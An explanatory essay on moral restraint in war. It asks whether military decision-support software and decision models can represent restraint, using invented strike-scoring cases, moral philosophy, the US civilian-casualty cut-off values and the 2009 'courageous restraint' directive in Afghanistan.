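# Moral restraint in war and whether AI decision support can represent it

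## What restraint in war is, and what a decision model does

Moral restraint in war means holding back, for a moral reason, from force that is available and seems advantageous, permitted or ordered. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the limits of fighting since the ancient Greeks. A newer question arises because military staffs now plan with software that compares possible actions and ranks them by expected advantage. Sometimes a commander chooses a lower-ranked option because the top one seems morally wrong. It is unclear whether a decision model, a set of programmed rules or a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) could represent that choice as restraint, or only as a mistake.

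*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Afghanistan, taken from a US colonel's account. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building. The soldiers do not know who is inside. It could be families, people held by the Taliban, people sheltering from the war, or nobody. The soldiers see three options: destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw and leave the place to the enemy. If the only aim is to remove the fighters at little risk to the soldiers, the air strike is probably the best option. A commander who orders the approach instead gives up some of the strike's advantage and puts soldiers in danger to protect people who may not be there.

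### Four kinds of restraint

The commander at the apartment building accepts risk or loss to protect others. The soldiers still use force, but they hold back from the form that is safest for them.

Sparing a lawful target is different from following a rule, because no rule requires it. A soldier has an enemy sentry in his rifle sights while the sentry eats breakfast. The law of war allows the shot, because an enemy combatant remains a lawful target even while eating, unless he has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. The soldier chooses not to shoot, which leaves the enemy with one more fighter the next day.

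A soldier who refuses an order defies authority. For example, a lieutenant orders a private to shoot two prisoners because the platoon has nobody to guard them, and the private refuses. The law supports the private's refusal, but a soldier may also believe that a lawful order is wrong.

The last kind is declining to retaliate. For example, a government might not strike back after rockets kill five soldiers at a base, even though it knows where the launchers are, has aircraft ready and has publicly promised to answer any attack. This choice is hard to model because much of the harm lies in what the attacker may later feel free to do. The same choice arises on the largest scale with nuclear weapons.

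Holding fire for other reasons does not count as restraint in this sense. A soldier who lets the sentry live to save ammunition or keep a position hidden is being prudent, though a distant observer could not tell that soldier from one showing restraint.

### The parts of a decision model

A textbook decision model consists of a list of options, the possible outcomes of each option, a probability for each outcome, and an objective function, which is the quantity the model maximizes or minimizes. The model compares options by their expected values. It calculates an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

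Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner in the apartment building example gives 10 points to clearing the roof and 0 to leaving the fighters where they are, and subtracts 5 points if an approach fails and soldiers die. The planner thinks an air strike has a 90 per cent chance of clearing the roof and an approach has a 60 per cent chance.

Air strike: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

Approach: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −5) = 4

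Withdrawal is certain to leave the fighters in place, so it scores 0. The model therefore ranks the air strike first, the approach second and withdrawal last. The air strike's score of 9 is an average over many repetitions of the same situation, in which each strike scores either 10 or 0.

The calculation leaves out the people who may be inside the building. If the planner added a forecast, such as an even chance that a family is there, the ranking would not change, because the objective function gives the same value to a strike that kills a family and a strike on an empty house. Better information about civilians changes a model's recommendations only if the objective function, or a rule applied alongside it, gives civilians weight. This can be done in several ways, with quite different effects.

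Not all software that ranks options has these parts in a form anyone can inspect. A language model that drafts plans of attack may not contain a table of points. Whatever makes it rank one plan above another came from its training, and a user has to infer it from the answers.

### Decision support and weapons that select their own targets

A decision support system sorts information, predicts outcomes or proposes actions to a person, who then decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that one system may do only one of these things. Only a system that proposes actions needs an objective function or some other way to rank them. A program that flags vehicles in drone video does not rank actions, so it has no ranking that could include or omit restraint, although its flags still affect where users look.

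Autonomous weapons are commonly characterised as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States still disagree about whether the definition should list all three functions. India, Japan and Singapore want it to, while most other states think "select" already covers "identify" and that listing both may exclude too many weapons.

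An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of a program for finding temporary command centres. If its training data contain too little about local religious or cultural practice, it may classify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. An officer who knows the district could still see the mistake and hold back. With an autonomous weapon, any restraint must come from the design or from instructions given before launch, unless an operator is watching and can intervene.

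The line is less firm in practice than in theory. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it on its own. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same equipment can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how a unit sets it up.

The best-known decision support system in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). For a confirmed target, it recommends strike options, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human gives the final go-ahead, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. US defence officials say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more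 than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, this year's American campaign there, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Much of its work is more ordinary. Marines file situation reports through it, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting advanced systems for uses from logistics to cyber operations, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*.

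The officials' figure for Iran averages about one target every three minutes. This rate doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. Still, a commander needs time to notice that the best-ranked option is wrong. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it.

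One experiment found no evidence of automation bias, the widely feared tendency of people to simply accept what a machine proposes. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger came near friendly soldiers, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a phone or a camera. The cadets used a mouse to aim a crosshair and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of those labels were false. Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. But the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. A commander with a ranked list of strikes on distant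 places has much less to check it against, so the result probably has little bearing on that commander's decisions.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already limits what a commander may do about the roof. It places duties on people. The ICRC told the United Nations that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

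Under the rule of distinction, which ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* names among the basic principles, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An apartment building is normally a civilian object. Fighters who shoot from its roof can turn it into a military objective, but the families inside remain civilians.

Even when the target is a proper military objective, the rule of proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. The test is what a commander could reasonably foresee, and no number defines "excessive".

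Precautions in attack are duties about how to carry out an attack. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. At the apartment building, this might mean watching for another hour or using a smaller weapon. Failed precautions can kill many civilians. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV reports that later investigations raised the question of whether outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process had contributed.

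Decision support could in principle help with precautions, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed systems, properly used, may reduce civilian harm. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

Van Diggelen and colleagues think that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance at the apartment building, given how much the soldiers do not know. This seems a little too strong, since the rules would forbid flattening a crowded building to stop one rifleman. But in many less extreme cases, the law permits an attack without requiring it.

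Much restraint takes place in that middle ground, and a test that measures ethics by the law will miss it. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct when it matched the law and the rules of engagement, which told the cadets to fire once they had positively identified hostile intent. In some films the correct decision was therefore to shoot, and holding fire for any reason counted as an error. That scoring is reasonable for those films, because a stranger was aiming a rifle at the cadet's comrades. But the same method might count mercy as an error in the case of the sentry at breakfast.

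### Three questions about machines and restraint

A model can easily produce the restrained choice in the case of the apartment building. If a planner takes enough points off the air strike, the approach ranks first. The open question is whether the same numbers give tolerable answers in other cases.

A harder question is whether anyone can state the restraint before the situation arises. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem comes up, from realtime control, which they exercise while it is happening. People exercising prior control have time to think but know little about the circumstances, while those exercising realtime control know more but have less time. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. When people lay a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship, they settle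 less in advance, because they don't know which ship will come, or when. An enemy can also learn restraints that are written down in advance and take advantage of them, for example by shooting from the roofs of apartment buildings if an army never bombs them.

Whether a model recommends restraint for the right reason can affect what it recommends later. Suppose bombs are running short, so the planner subtracts 6 points for each one dropped. The air strike's score falls from 9 to 3, the approach still scores 4, and the model now recommends the approach, as the commander did. But it still gives no weight to the family in the building. When new bombs arrive and the planner reduces the deduction to 1 point, the air strike scores 8 and the model recommends it again.

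Engineers already face a practical version of this problem. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes software that cannot determine whether a fishing boat is military or civilian. A heat map over the image shows the operator that a harpoon on board raised the score for "military", and the operator can then discount it. Knowing why the software produced an output helps people predict its future errors.

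On that view, reasons matter because they determine what a system will do in the next case, so a model that protected the family however many bombs were available would be good enough. Others will say that even perfectly reliable behaviour is not restraint, because restraint requires someone who sees that the family matters and holds back for that reason.

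## One strike decision modelled in five ways

An invented case shows how the main ways of building restraint into a decision model differ. An army has located an enemy officer in a house on a street where civilians live. Its staff list three options and give each a military value in points, a forecast of civilian deaths, and a deduction for danger to their own soldiers.

| Option | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Deduction for own-side risk |
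|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| B: slower strike, with observers on the ground | 80 | 1 | 10 |
| C: hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the civilians gives A 100 points, B 70 and C nothing, so it recommends A, striking now. The army's commander prefers B, which scores 30 points lower but would spare about five people. Her staff could change the model in several ways so that it no longer recommends A. The changes look similar in this case, but they give different results when the stakes rise, the evidence is poor or the list of options changes.

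### A price on each civilian death

With a penalty, the model subtracts a fixed number of points, w, for each expected civilian death.

A: 100 − 6w

B: 80 − 10 − w = 70 − w

C: 0

B scores higher than A once w exceeds 6. If w is 10, for example, A scores 40 and B scores 60. If w exceeds 70, even B's score is negative and the model recommends holding, so the penalty can also be too large for the commander's purpose.

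Now suppose the officer is about to direct a major attack. Killing him at once would prevent it, so A is worth more than 100. The slower strike would come too late to stop the attack, so B is still worth 80. If A is worth 200, w must exceed 26 for B to score higher than A. If A is worth 1,000, w must exceed 186, but at that weight both strikes score below zero, so the model recommends holding.

| Value of A | A ranks first if w is | B ranks first if w is | C ranks first if w is |
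|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 6 | 6 to 70 | above 70 |
| 200 | below 26 | 26 to 70 | above 70 |
| 1,000 | below about 167 | never | above about 167 |

Once A is worth more than 420 points, no penalty puts B first. As the penalty rises, the model switches straight from the fast strike to no strike and never recommends B, which the commander chose. This is partly because B's value stays at 80. If B were always worth 80 per cent as much as A, the penalty needed for B to beat A would rise only to 10 when A is worth 200 and to 42 when A is worth 1,000. It would still rise with A's value, so whatever fixed penalty the staff choose, the model will rank A above B if A's military value is large enough.

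They could avoid this by capping military value. If no strike can count for more than 300 points, any w between 46 and 70 ranks B first, however high the stakes. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), the philosopher Martin Smith describes a similar device for a stock example, the choice between one death and many mild headaches. If each further headache adds half as much harm as the one before, no number of headaches adds up to a death. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. A cap on military value has the same fault, because above the cap a strike that saves ten thousand soldiers counts no more than one that saves a thousand.

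Defenders of penalties can reply that restraint should give way at some point. If the officer were about to order a massacre, many people would accept A. The proportionality rule also compares civilian harm with military advantage, so a penalty resembles it more closely in form than a fixed limit on deaths does, although the law sets no value for w.

A more practical weakness is that the result depends on numbers that people can adjust. With w at 10, a staff officer who wants the fast strike only has to raise its military value from 100 to just over 120. A programming error can also change the result. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They gave large negative scores to predicted outcomes that broke a law, with the largest for harming a human. Nallur warns that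 a small change in the code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

### A limit on civilian deaths

A hard constraint excludes an option however valuable it is. If the staff allow at most 2 expected civilian deaths per strike, the model drops A and compares B (70 points) with C (0 points). It selects B whether A is worth 100 points or a million. Armies have used such numerical limits in campaigns, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin built constraints into a prototype controller for armed robots.

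Nallur explains that constraints appeal to engineers because a system that satisfies one is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state. In the strike case, that certainty covers only the forecast. If the staff expect one death but twelve people are sheltering in the cellar, the strike falls within the model's limit and still kills them.

The limit can also lower the best score the planner can achieve. Economists measure this effect with a shadow price, which is the amount that score would rise if the limit were loosened by one unit. A single strike illustrates this poorly, because raising the limit from 2 deaths to 3 changes nothing and A becomes available only at 6. Suppose instead that the army has 100 such targets and a limit of 200 civilian deaths for the whole campaign. Using slow strikes on every target would kill 100 civilians and score 7,000. Each switch from a slow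 strike to a fast one adds 30 points and 5 deaths, so the planner can make 20 switches, for a total score of 7,600. A limit of 205 would allow one more switch and add 30 points, so the shadow price is 6 points per permitted death.

Six is also the penalty at which A and B tie. If A were worth 200, each switch would add 130 points for the same 5 deaths, and the shadow price and the tying penalty would both be 26. The shadow price changes with the stakes because a limit fixes the number of deaths, whereas a penalty fixes the value of a death and lets the number vary. People sometimes prefer limits because they don't want to put a value on a life, but a limit still implies one, and often nobody has worked out what it is. The commander could fairly answer that she never agreed to trade deaths for points at that rate, and would refuse to go over the limit whether each extra death gained 6 points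 or 26.

Whether a limit applies to each strike or to the whole campaign makes a large difference. The campaign limit allows 20 fast strikes, but a limit of 2 deaths per strike would exclude all of them. Neither limit penalises deaths within it, so a strike worth 71 points with 2 expected deaths would beat B, which scores 70 with only 1. The staff could correct this by adding a penalty for those deaths. They might also need a separate rule for disasters, because a 1 per cent chance of killing 150 people is only 1.5 expected deaths, which is within the per-strike limit.

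A fixed limit on deaths cannot represent proportionality either, because proportionality also depends on what the strike is for. Two deaths might be excessive if the target were a single truck. Nallur knew of no controller of this type that could judge whether a response was proportionate.

### Civilian deaths first

A lexical ordering ranks the options by civilian deaths and uses military value only to break ties. C causes no civilian deaths, so it always ranks first, even above an option worth a million points with a one in a hundred chance of killing one civilian. An army that followed this ordering could hardly fight in any town. A pacifist may think that result is correct, but the commander didn't when she chose B.

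C's advantage depends on whose killings the model counts. Suppose the enemy officer will shell a village and kill three civilians if he lives. If the model counts every civilian death, C leads to three and B to one, so the model recommends B, the slower strike. If it counts only the civilians killed by the army using it, it still recommends C.

The staff could also give the mission priority until an option reaches a set score. The model would find every option that scores at least 60 before any deduction for civilian deaths, then choose the one with the fewest deaths. It would choose B, even if A were worth 1,000 points. This rule fits the commander's choice quite well, but it would also allow a strike that killed 500 people if no other option reached 60 points, so it needs a limit on deaths.

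Smith shows that making the penalty infinite does not produce a lexical ordering in an ordinary model. A doctor has three drugs that would each cure a dying patient, with chances of a fatal reaction of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the three drugs tie and the model allows the doctor to choose any of them. In the strike case, if holding were impossible, A and B would tie at minus infinity and the model would rank six deaths as no worse than one.

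Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), introduced a fix in which the model scores each kind of value separately. It can then compare expected deaths before anything else, so an option with one expected death ranks above an option with six. But very small risks remain a problem. A model that puts deaths strictly first would forbid driving to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive carries a tiny chance of killing someone.

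### A limit on the chance of error

The forecasts so far concern bystanders, but the man in the house may not be the enemy officer. A probability limit forbids a strike if the chance that the target is a civilian exceeds a set figure, say 5 per cent. Suppose drone video alone leaves an 8 per cent chance of error and observers on the ground would reduce it to 2 per cent. The limit then rules out A, however valuable it is, and permits B. This is close to the legal requirement that attackers verify a target.

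The limit works less well when the army strikes often. Ten strikes that each have a 4 per cent chance of error all pass, but the chance that at least one of them hits a civilian by mistake is about 34 per cent (1 − 0.96¹⁰). After a hundred such strikes, that chance is about 98 per cent.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten identifications came from one unreliable informant, the chance of at least one error might stay near 4 per cent, but all ten strikes could be wrong together.

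Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use the problem of risk to argue against absolute moral prohibitions in general. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and someone who could save them by killing the skier doesn't know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, restates the argument and extends it to any theory that ranks one value wholly above another.

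Suppose it is always wrong to kill a civilian deliberately, whatever the benefit. If this ban applies whenever there is any chance that the target is a civilian, it rules out every strike, because no identification is perfect. If it applies only when the attacker is certain that the target is a civilian, it will almost never apply. The natural solution is a threshold, such as a 5 per cent chance. But then two strikes at 4 per cent are each permissible, whether or not the army carries out the other, while carrying out both is forbidden because together they have a 7.8 per cent chance of killing a civilian. Huemer thinks a sound theory should not have this result, because if each of two acts is right regardless of the other, doing both should be right as well.

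One reply is to ban only what a person intends. A pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but he seems to know whether he means them to. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be absolutely certain even of their own intentions. Huemer's further objection seems stronger. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government could claim that he intended to kill the inhabitants but did not care whether they were innocent. To condemn him, the ban must also cover killing people he has good reason to think innocent, and then someone must decide how good the reason has to be. In the strike case, this reply might help with the neighbours, but it doesn't help with mistaken identity, because the army intends to kill the man in the house.

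Another reply applies the threshold to the whole series of strikes. To keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent over ten strikes, each strike could have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of error. For the 2,000 targets that US officials counted in the first 96 hours of this year's campaign in Iran, the limit for each would be about one in 39,000. Huemer makes the same point about courts, which could never convict anyone if they had to keep the total chance of punishing an innocent person low over millions of trials. He also asks whose acts belong to the series. If each jury counts only its own verdicts, a jury that has already taken a risk needs stronger evidence than a new one. Such a rule seems less strange in an army, where one headquarters can keep count and slow down. But no intelligence staff could meet a standard of one in 39,000, so a large campaign would have to accept some mistakes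 or stop.

A third version of the threshold limits the risk to any one person but does not add together the risks to different people, so the ten strikes at 4 per cent are all acceptable. Huemer answers with an example in which the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more people than it would kill.

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
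- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, and there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent.
- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids shooting the brother but allows the destruction of one of ten cities, because each resident faces a risk of only 10 per cent. This is a convincing objection to the rule as it stands. A defender could limit the total number of victims, but would then have to add up risks to different people after all.

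Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith keep the strict priority but leave risks below a certain size out of the model, which would allow the drive to the pharmacy. But a planner can divide one large risk into many small ones and ignore each of them, and Smith accepts that such a cut-off could make the whole framework fail. He therefore proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than how improbable. This seems unlikely to help much with air strikes, because mistaken identity is a fairly normal event in war. On Smith's view, an army probably could not ignore that risk even when it was improbable.

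Huemer would give up strict priority. If a wrong that is certain to occur has a weight of 500, a 4 per cent chance of it has a weight of 20, and ten strikes that each carry that chance have a total weight of 200. This removes the paradox about pairs of strikes. But it is also a return to the penalty, which a large enough military value will outweigh. Penalties handle uncertain facts better than absolute rules, which give odd results there but hold when the stakes are high. An army could use a penalty for ordinary decisions and add a limit that no military value can override, though the limit would still need a threshold.

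### Taking the fast strike off the list

The simplest method is to delete A before the model runs. The model then compares B with C and recommends B, as it did under the limit of 2 deaths.

The difference is what people can see afterwards. Under the hard constraint, the software can record that A scored 100, that the limit on deaths excluded it, and that the chosen option scored 30 points less. Nallur lists the ability to report which constraint blocked an action as an advantage of constraints. If someone has deleted A, the output shows only that B scored 70 points more than holding. Nobody reviewing the choice later can tell that restraint lowered the score, or by how much.

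Deletion also doesn't respond to new facts. If the neighbours leave and the forecast for A falls from six deaths to none, A becomes available again under the hard constraint, but under deletion it stays unavailable until somebody remembers to restore it.

Still, some options probably should never reach the list. A staff officer who wrote down "shoot the prisoners", scored it and rejected it because of a penalty would alarm most colleagues, even though he got the right answer. For acts like that, it may be good to hide what is lost by ruling them out. Hiding the loss is harder to defend for the fast strike, which a reasonable commander might choose in some circumstances.

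An option can also be missing because nobody thought of it, and this can remove restraint as easily as create it. With a penalty of 10 per death, A scores 40, B scores 60 and C scores 0. If the software never generates B, the slower and more humane strike, it recommends A even though the penalty hasn't changed.

### Rewriting any morality as a ranking

Several of these models reproduce the commander's choice by ranking B first. Some philosophers claim more broadly that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as an instruction to maximize something. They call this consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome.

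The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains the usual procedure, which is to rank the outcomes of the acts a theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. The outcome includes the act itself, so "a soldier shot a prisoner" can lower an outcome's rank however much good follows. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes roughly an instruction to each person to treat her own lies as infinitely bad. For the limit of 2 civilian deaths, the ranking is B, then C, then A. If a programmer scored them 3, 2 and 1, software that picks the highest score would obey the limit.

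Philosophers rewrite theories of duties as rankings for different reasons. Some like consequentialism but want to avoid its harsher results, such as having to kill an innocent person whenever that produces slightly more happiness. Others want to show that the two kinds of theory differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar has a practical aim, which is to apply decision theory to a theory of duties when the facts are uncertain.

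Lazar's purpose requires more than a ranking, however. The scores 3, 2 and 1 rank B above C and C above A, but they don't measure how much better each plan is. Suppose a new plan has an even chance of ending like B or like A. With these scores it averages 2 and ties with holding. If A scores −100 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but the new plan averages −48.5 and is far worse than holding. The limit on deaths doesn't determine which number to use, and if the programmer chooses minus infinity, the problem with the doctor's three drugs returns.

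Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that some moral theories cannot be rewritten in consequentialist form. He asks only for a single ranking of outcomes whose top items, on any finite list of options, are exactly the ones the theory permits. Such a ranking exists only if the theory meets three conditions.

**The same options must be right for everyone.** Many people believe they must not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. If our army kills a civilian in one outcome and an allied army does in another, then on this view we should choose the second and the ally should choose the first, so no single ranking fits both armies. Other philosophers give each agent a separate ranking, but Brown replies that there is then no one thing that everybody ought to maximize. Brown's objection hardly matters to a programmer whose software serves one army, because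 the software needs only that army's ranking.

**There must always be a right option.** Suppose an army has an absolute duty not to kill civilians and an absolute duty to defend a village, and can defend it only by killing civilians. On a strict view, whatever the army does is wrong. The model cannot represent this, because a ranking of a finite list always has at least one option at the top, and that option counts as right. Brown finds such dilemmas implausible and accepts that the model excludes them, though a soldier who has faced one may disagree.

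**If one option is right and another wrong, the wrong one cannot become right on a different list that still includes the right one.** Theories that require only a good enough result break this condition. Brown imagines a rule that permits any act producing at least 80 per cent of the best available total wellbeing. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Replacing the 120 option with one that produces 60 lowers the threshold to 80, which makes 100 and 80 both right. No fixed ranking can place 100 above 80 on one list and equal to it on another. A commander who accepts any plan that does nearly as well as the best one follows a rule of this kind.

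None of these limits prevents a model from ranking B above A, so Brown's proof still allows a ranking to represent most restraint like the commander's. This is a modest result, because one can build the ranking after seeing the choice, and some ranking would also have fitted A or C. A ranking can fit her choice even if she thinks A is better for herself and refuses it anyway, which the economist Amartya Sen called commitment. To predict or guide her next decision, someone has to settle the ranking beforehand. The rewriting procedure doesn't help with that, because it starts from a list of what is right and wrong.

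The rewriting also does not show that restraint is a form of calculation, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same method works in the other direction. A Kantian can hold that an act is right when it shows proper respect for humanity, then add that it does so exactly when it maximizes pleasure. This theory permits the same acts as utilitarianism, but few people would conclude that utilitarians are therefore Kantians.

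A ranking that matches a moral view's verdicts may also give the wrong explanation for them. Early critics such as W. D. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is a bad outcome, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong, not the other way round. Brown sets this question aside because his definition concerns only which acts are right, not why. Martin Smith similarly thinks decision theory is flexible enough to reproduce the verdicts of rival moral views, but leaves open whether it can be faithful to their motives.

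The philosopher Christopher Howard describes a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A ranking can forbid the killing by placing outcomes in which you kill below outcomes in which others do. Howard objects that this makes your reason a self-indulgent wish to avoid being a killer, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. Defenders of consequentializing answer that the victim's value can explain why you ought to prefer not to kill, so the ranking need not reflect a selfish motive.

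That answer works only if whoever builds the ranking chooses carefully what it measures. Suppose the staff give an infinite penalty to civilian deaths that their own army causes, and an ally offers to carry out the fast strike. The model scores the ally's strike at 100 points with no penalty and recommends handing over the coordinates, even though the same six people are expected to die.

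## Limits on civilian deaths and the risk soldiers accept to keep them

From the early 2000s until 2018, the US military set numerical limits on the civilian casualties a commander could expect from a strike and still approve it. It came to call each limit a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. This resembles the limit of 2 deaths in the invented case, except that someone more senior could still approve a strike above the cut-off value. Adams (2017) describes the value as the maximum number of possible casualties per strike that a decision maker has the authority to approve.

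### The American cut-off value

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the defense secretary or the president set a civilian casualty cutoff for each operation. If neither had set one, a regional commander could. If the casualty estimate for a target exceeded the cutoff, the command had to send the target to the secretary or the president for review, unless they had delegated that decision.

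Analysts calculated the estimate by multiplying the number of people at risk by a casualty factor. Suppose an apartment block near the target has 6,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the weapon's reach, and a reference table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet. That puts 12 people at risk. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the danger area and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half, so the estimate is either 12 or 3. With a cut-off of 5, moving the aim point a short distance could change whether the strike needs higher approval.

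The instruction warns staff never to present the result as a precise count. The result leaves out weapon malfunctions, passers-by nobody could predict, and secondary explosions. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and would have refused if he had known.

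The limits originated in an event on 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan, when a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car. A military lawyer said that the four people around him might be civilians, the general held fire, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the Predator cell, told Defense Daily that US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree in advance on limits for civilian deaths. Commanders could then cite a number when lawyers questioned a strike. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

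During the later campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes needed more than his limit allowed. He would phone General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night, and ask for a limit of 15 civilian deaths. By his account, Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. This suggests that the limit did little more than require a phone call. But Gersten's account covers only the calls he made, and the prospect of waking a general may have stopped some officers from proposing poorly justified strikes at all.

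The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the civilian protection group PAX, also thinks it served little purpose, because the military did not check its forecasts against actual deaths. He recalls that in 2003 he used old census figures for Iraq. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that the zero limit was much stricter than the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

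Deptula's objection is serious, because a model that counts only the deaths from a strike leaves out the deaths from delay. He also showed that a commander can sometimes avoid choosing between the two. When Iraqi forces parked anti-aircraft missiles beside mosques, he had his crews drop 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive.

### Courageous restraint in Afghanistan

International forces caused 828 civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008, 39 per cent of that year's total, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In May 2009, American aircraft killed at least 26 civilians during a long firefight in the village of Garani. *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that US Central Command judged the strikes lawful but advised giving more weight to avoiding civilian casualties when there was no direct or imminent threat.

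General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force, issued a tactical directive on 2 July 2009 that set no numerical limit on civilian deaths. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) describes it as much clearer than earlier guidance about air support for troops in combat and searches of Afghan houses. *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (Pulitzer Center, 2009) reports that an official had said beforehand that troops would have to break away from fights with militants hiding among villagers. Soldiers under fire might therefore have to leave without the air strike that would have ended the fight. The policy became known as "courageous restraint".

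Civilian deaths fell quickly at first. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that NATO counted 19 civilian deaths caused by its forces from the start of July to late August 2009, compared with 151 in roughly the same period a year earlier. Those figures cover only about two months, but the Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* describes a significant reduction through 2013, which it credits to leadership, learning and analysis as well as new guidance. Christopher Kolenda, who helped to produce that research, had advised McChrystal. However, a 2011 study for the US military by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis found the directives less than ideally effective, according to The Nation (2013).

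Many soldiers believed the policy was getting troops killed. British soldiers and Royal Marines told the Daily Telegraph that it endangered them, and Truthdig's *‘Courageous Restraint’ Questioned* noted that NATO troops had just had their deadliest month since 2001. Military spokesmen had blamed the previous summer's record losses on the arrival of more troops and a push into Taliban areas. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* gives a similar explanation and adds that the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive of this kind. The policy is therefore unlikely to have caused a large, lasting rise in troop deaths. But comparing those two years can't rule out extra deaths in 2009 and 2010, when the rules were new and losses rose sharply.

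McChrystal's published argument was largely strategic. He warned against "winning tactical victories but suffering strategic defeats" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2009). A study funded by the US Air Force supported this argument, finding that districts where the NATO-led force killed or wounded civilians had, on average, six more violent clashes over the next six weeks than similar districts (Time, *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*).

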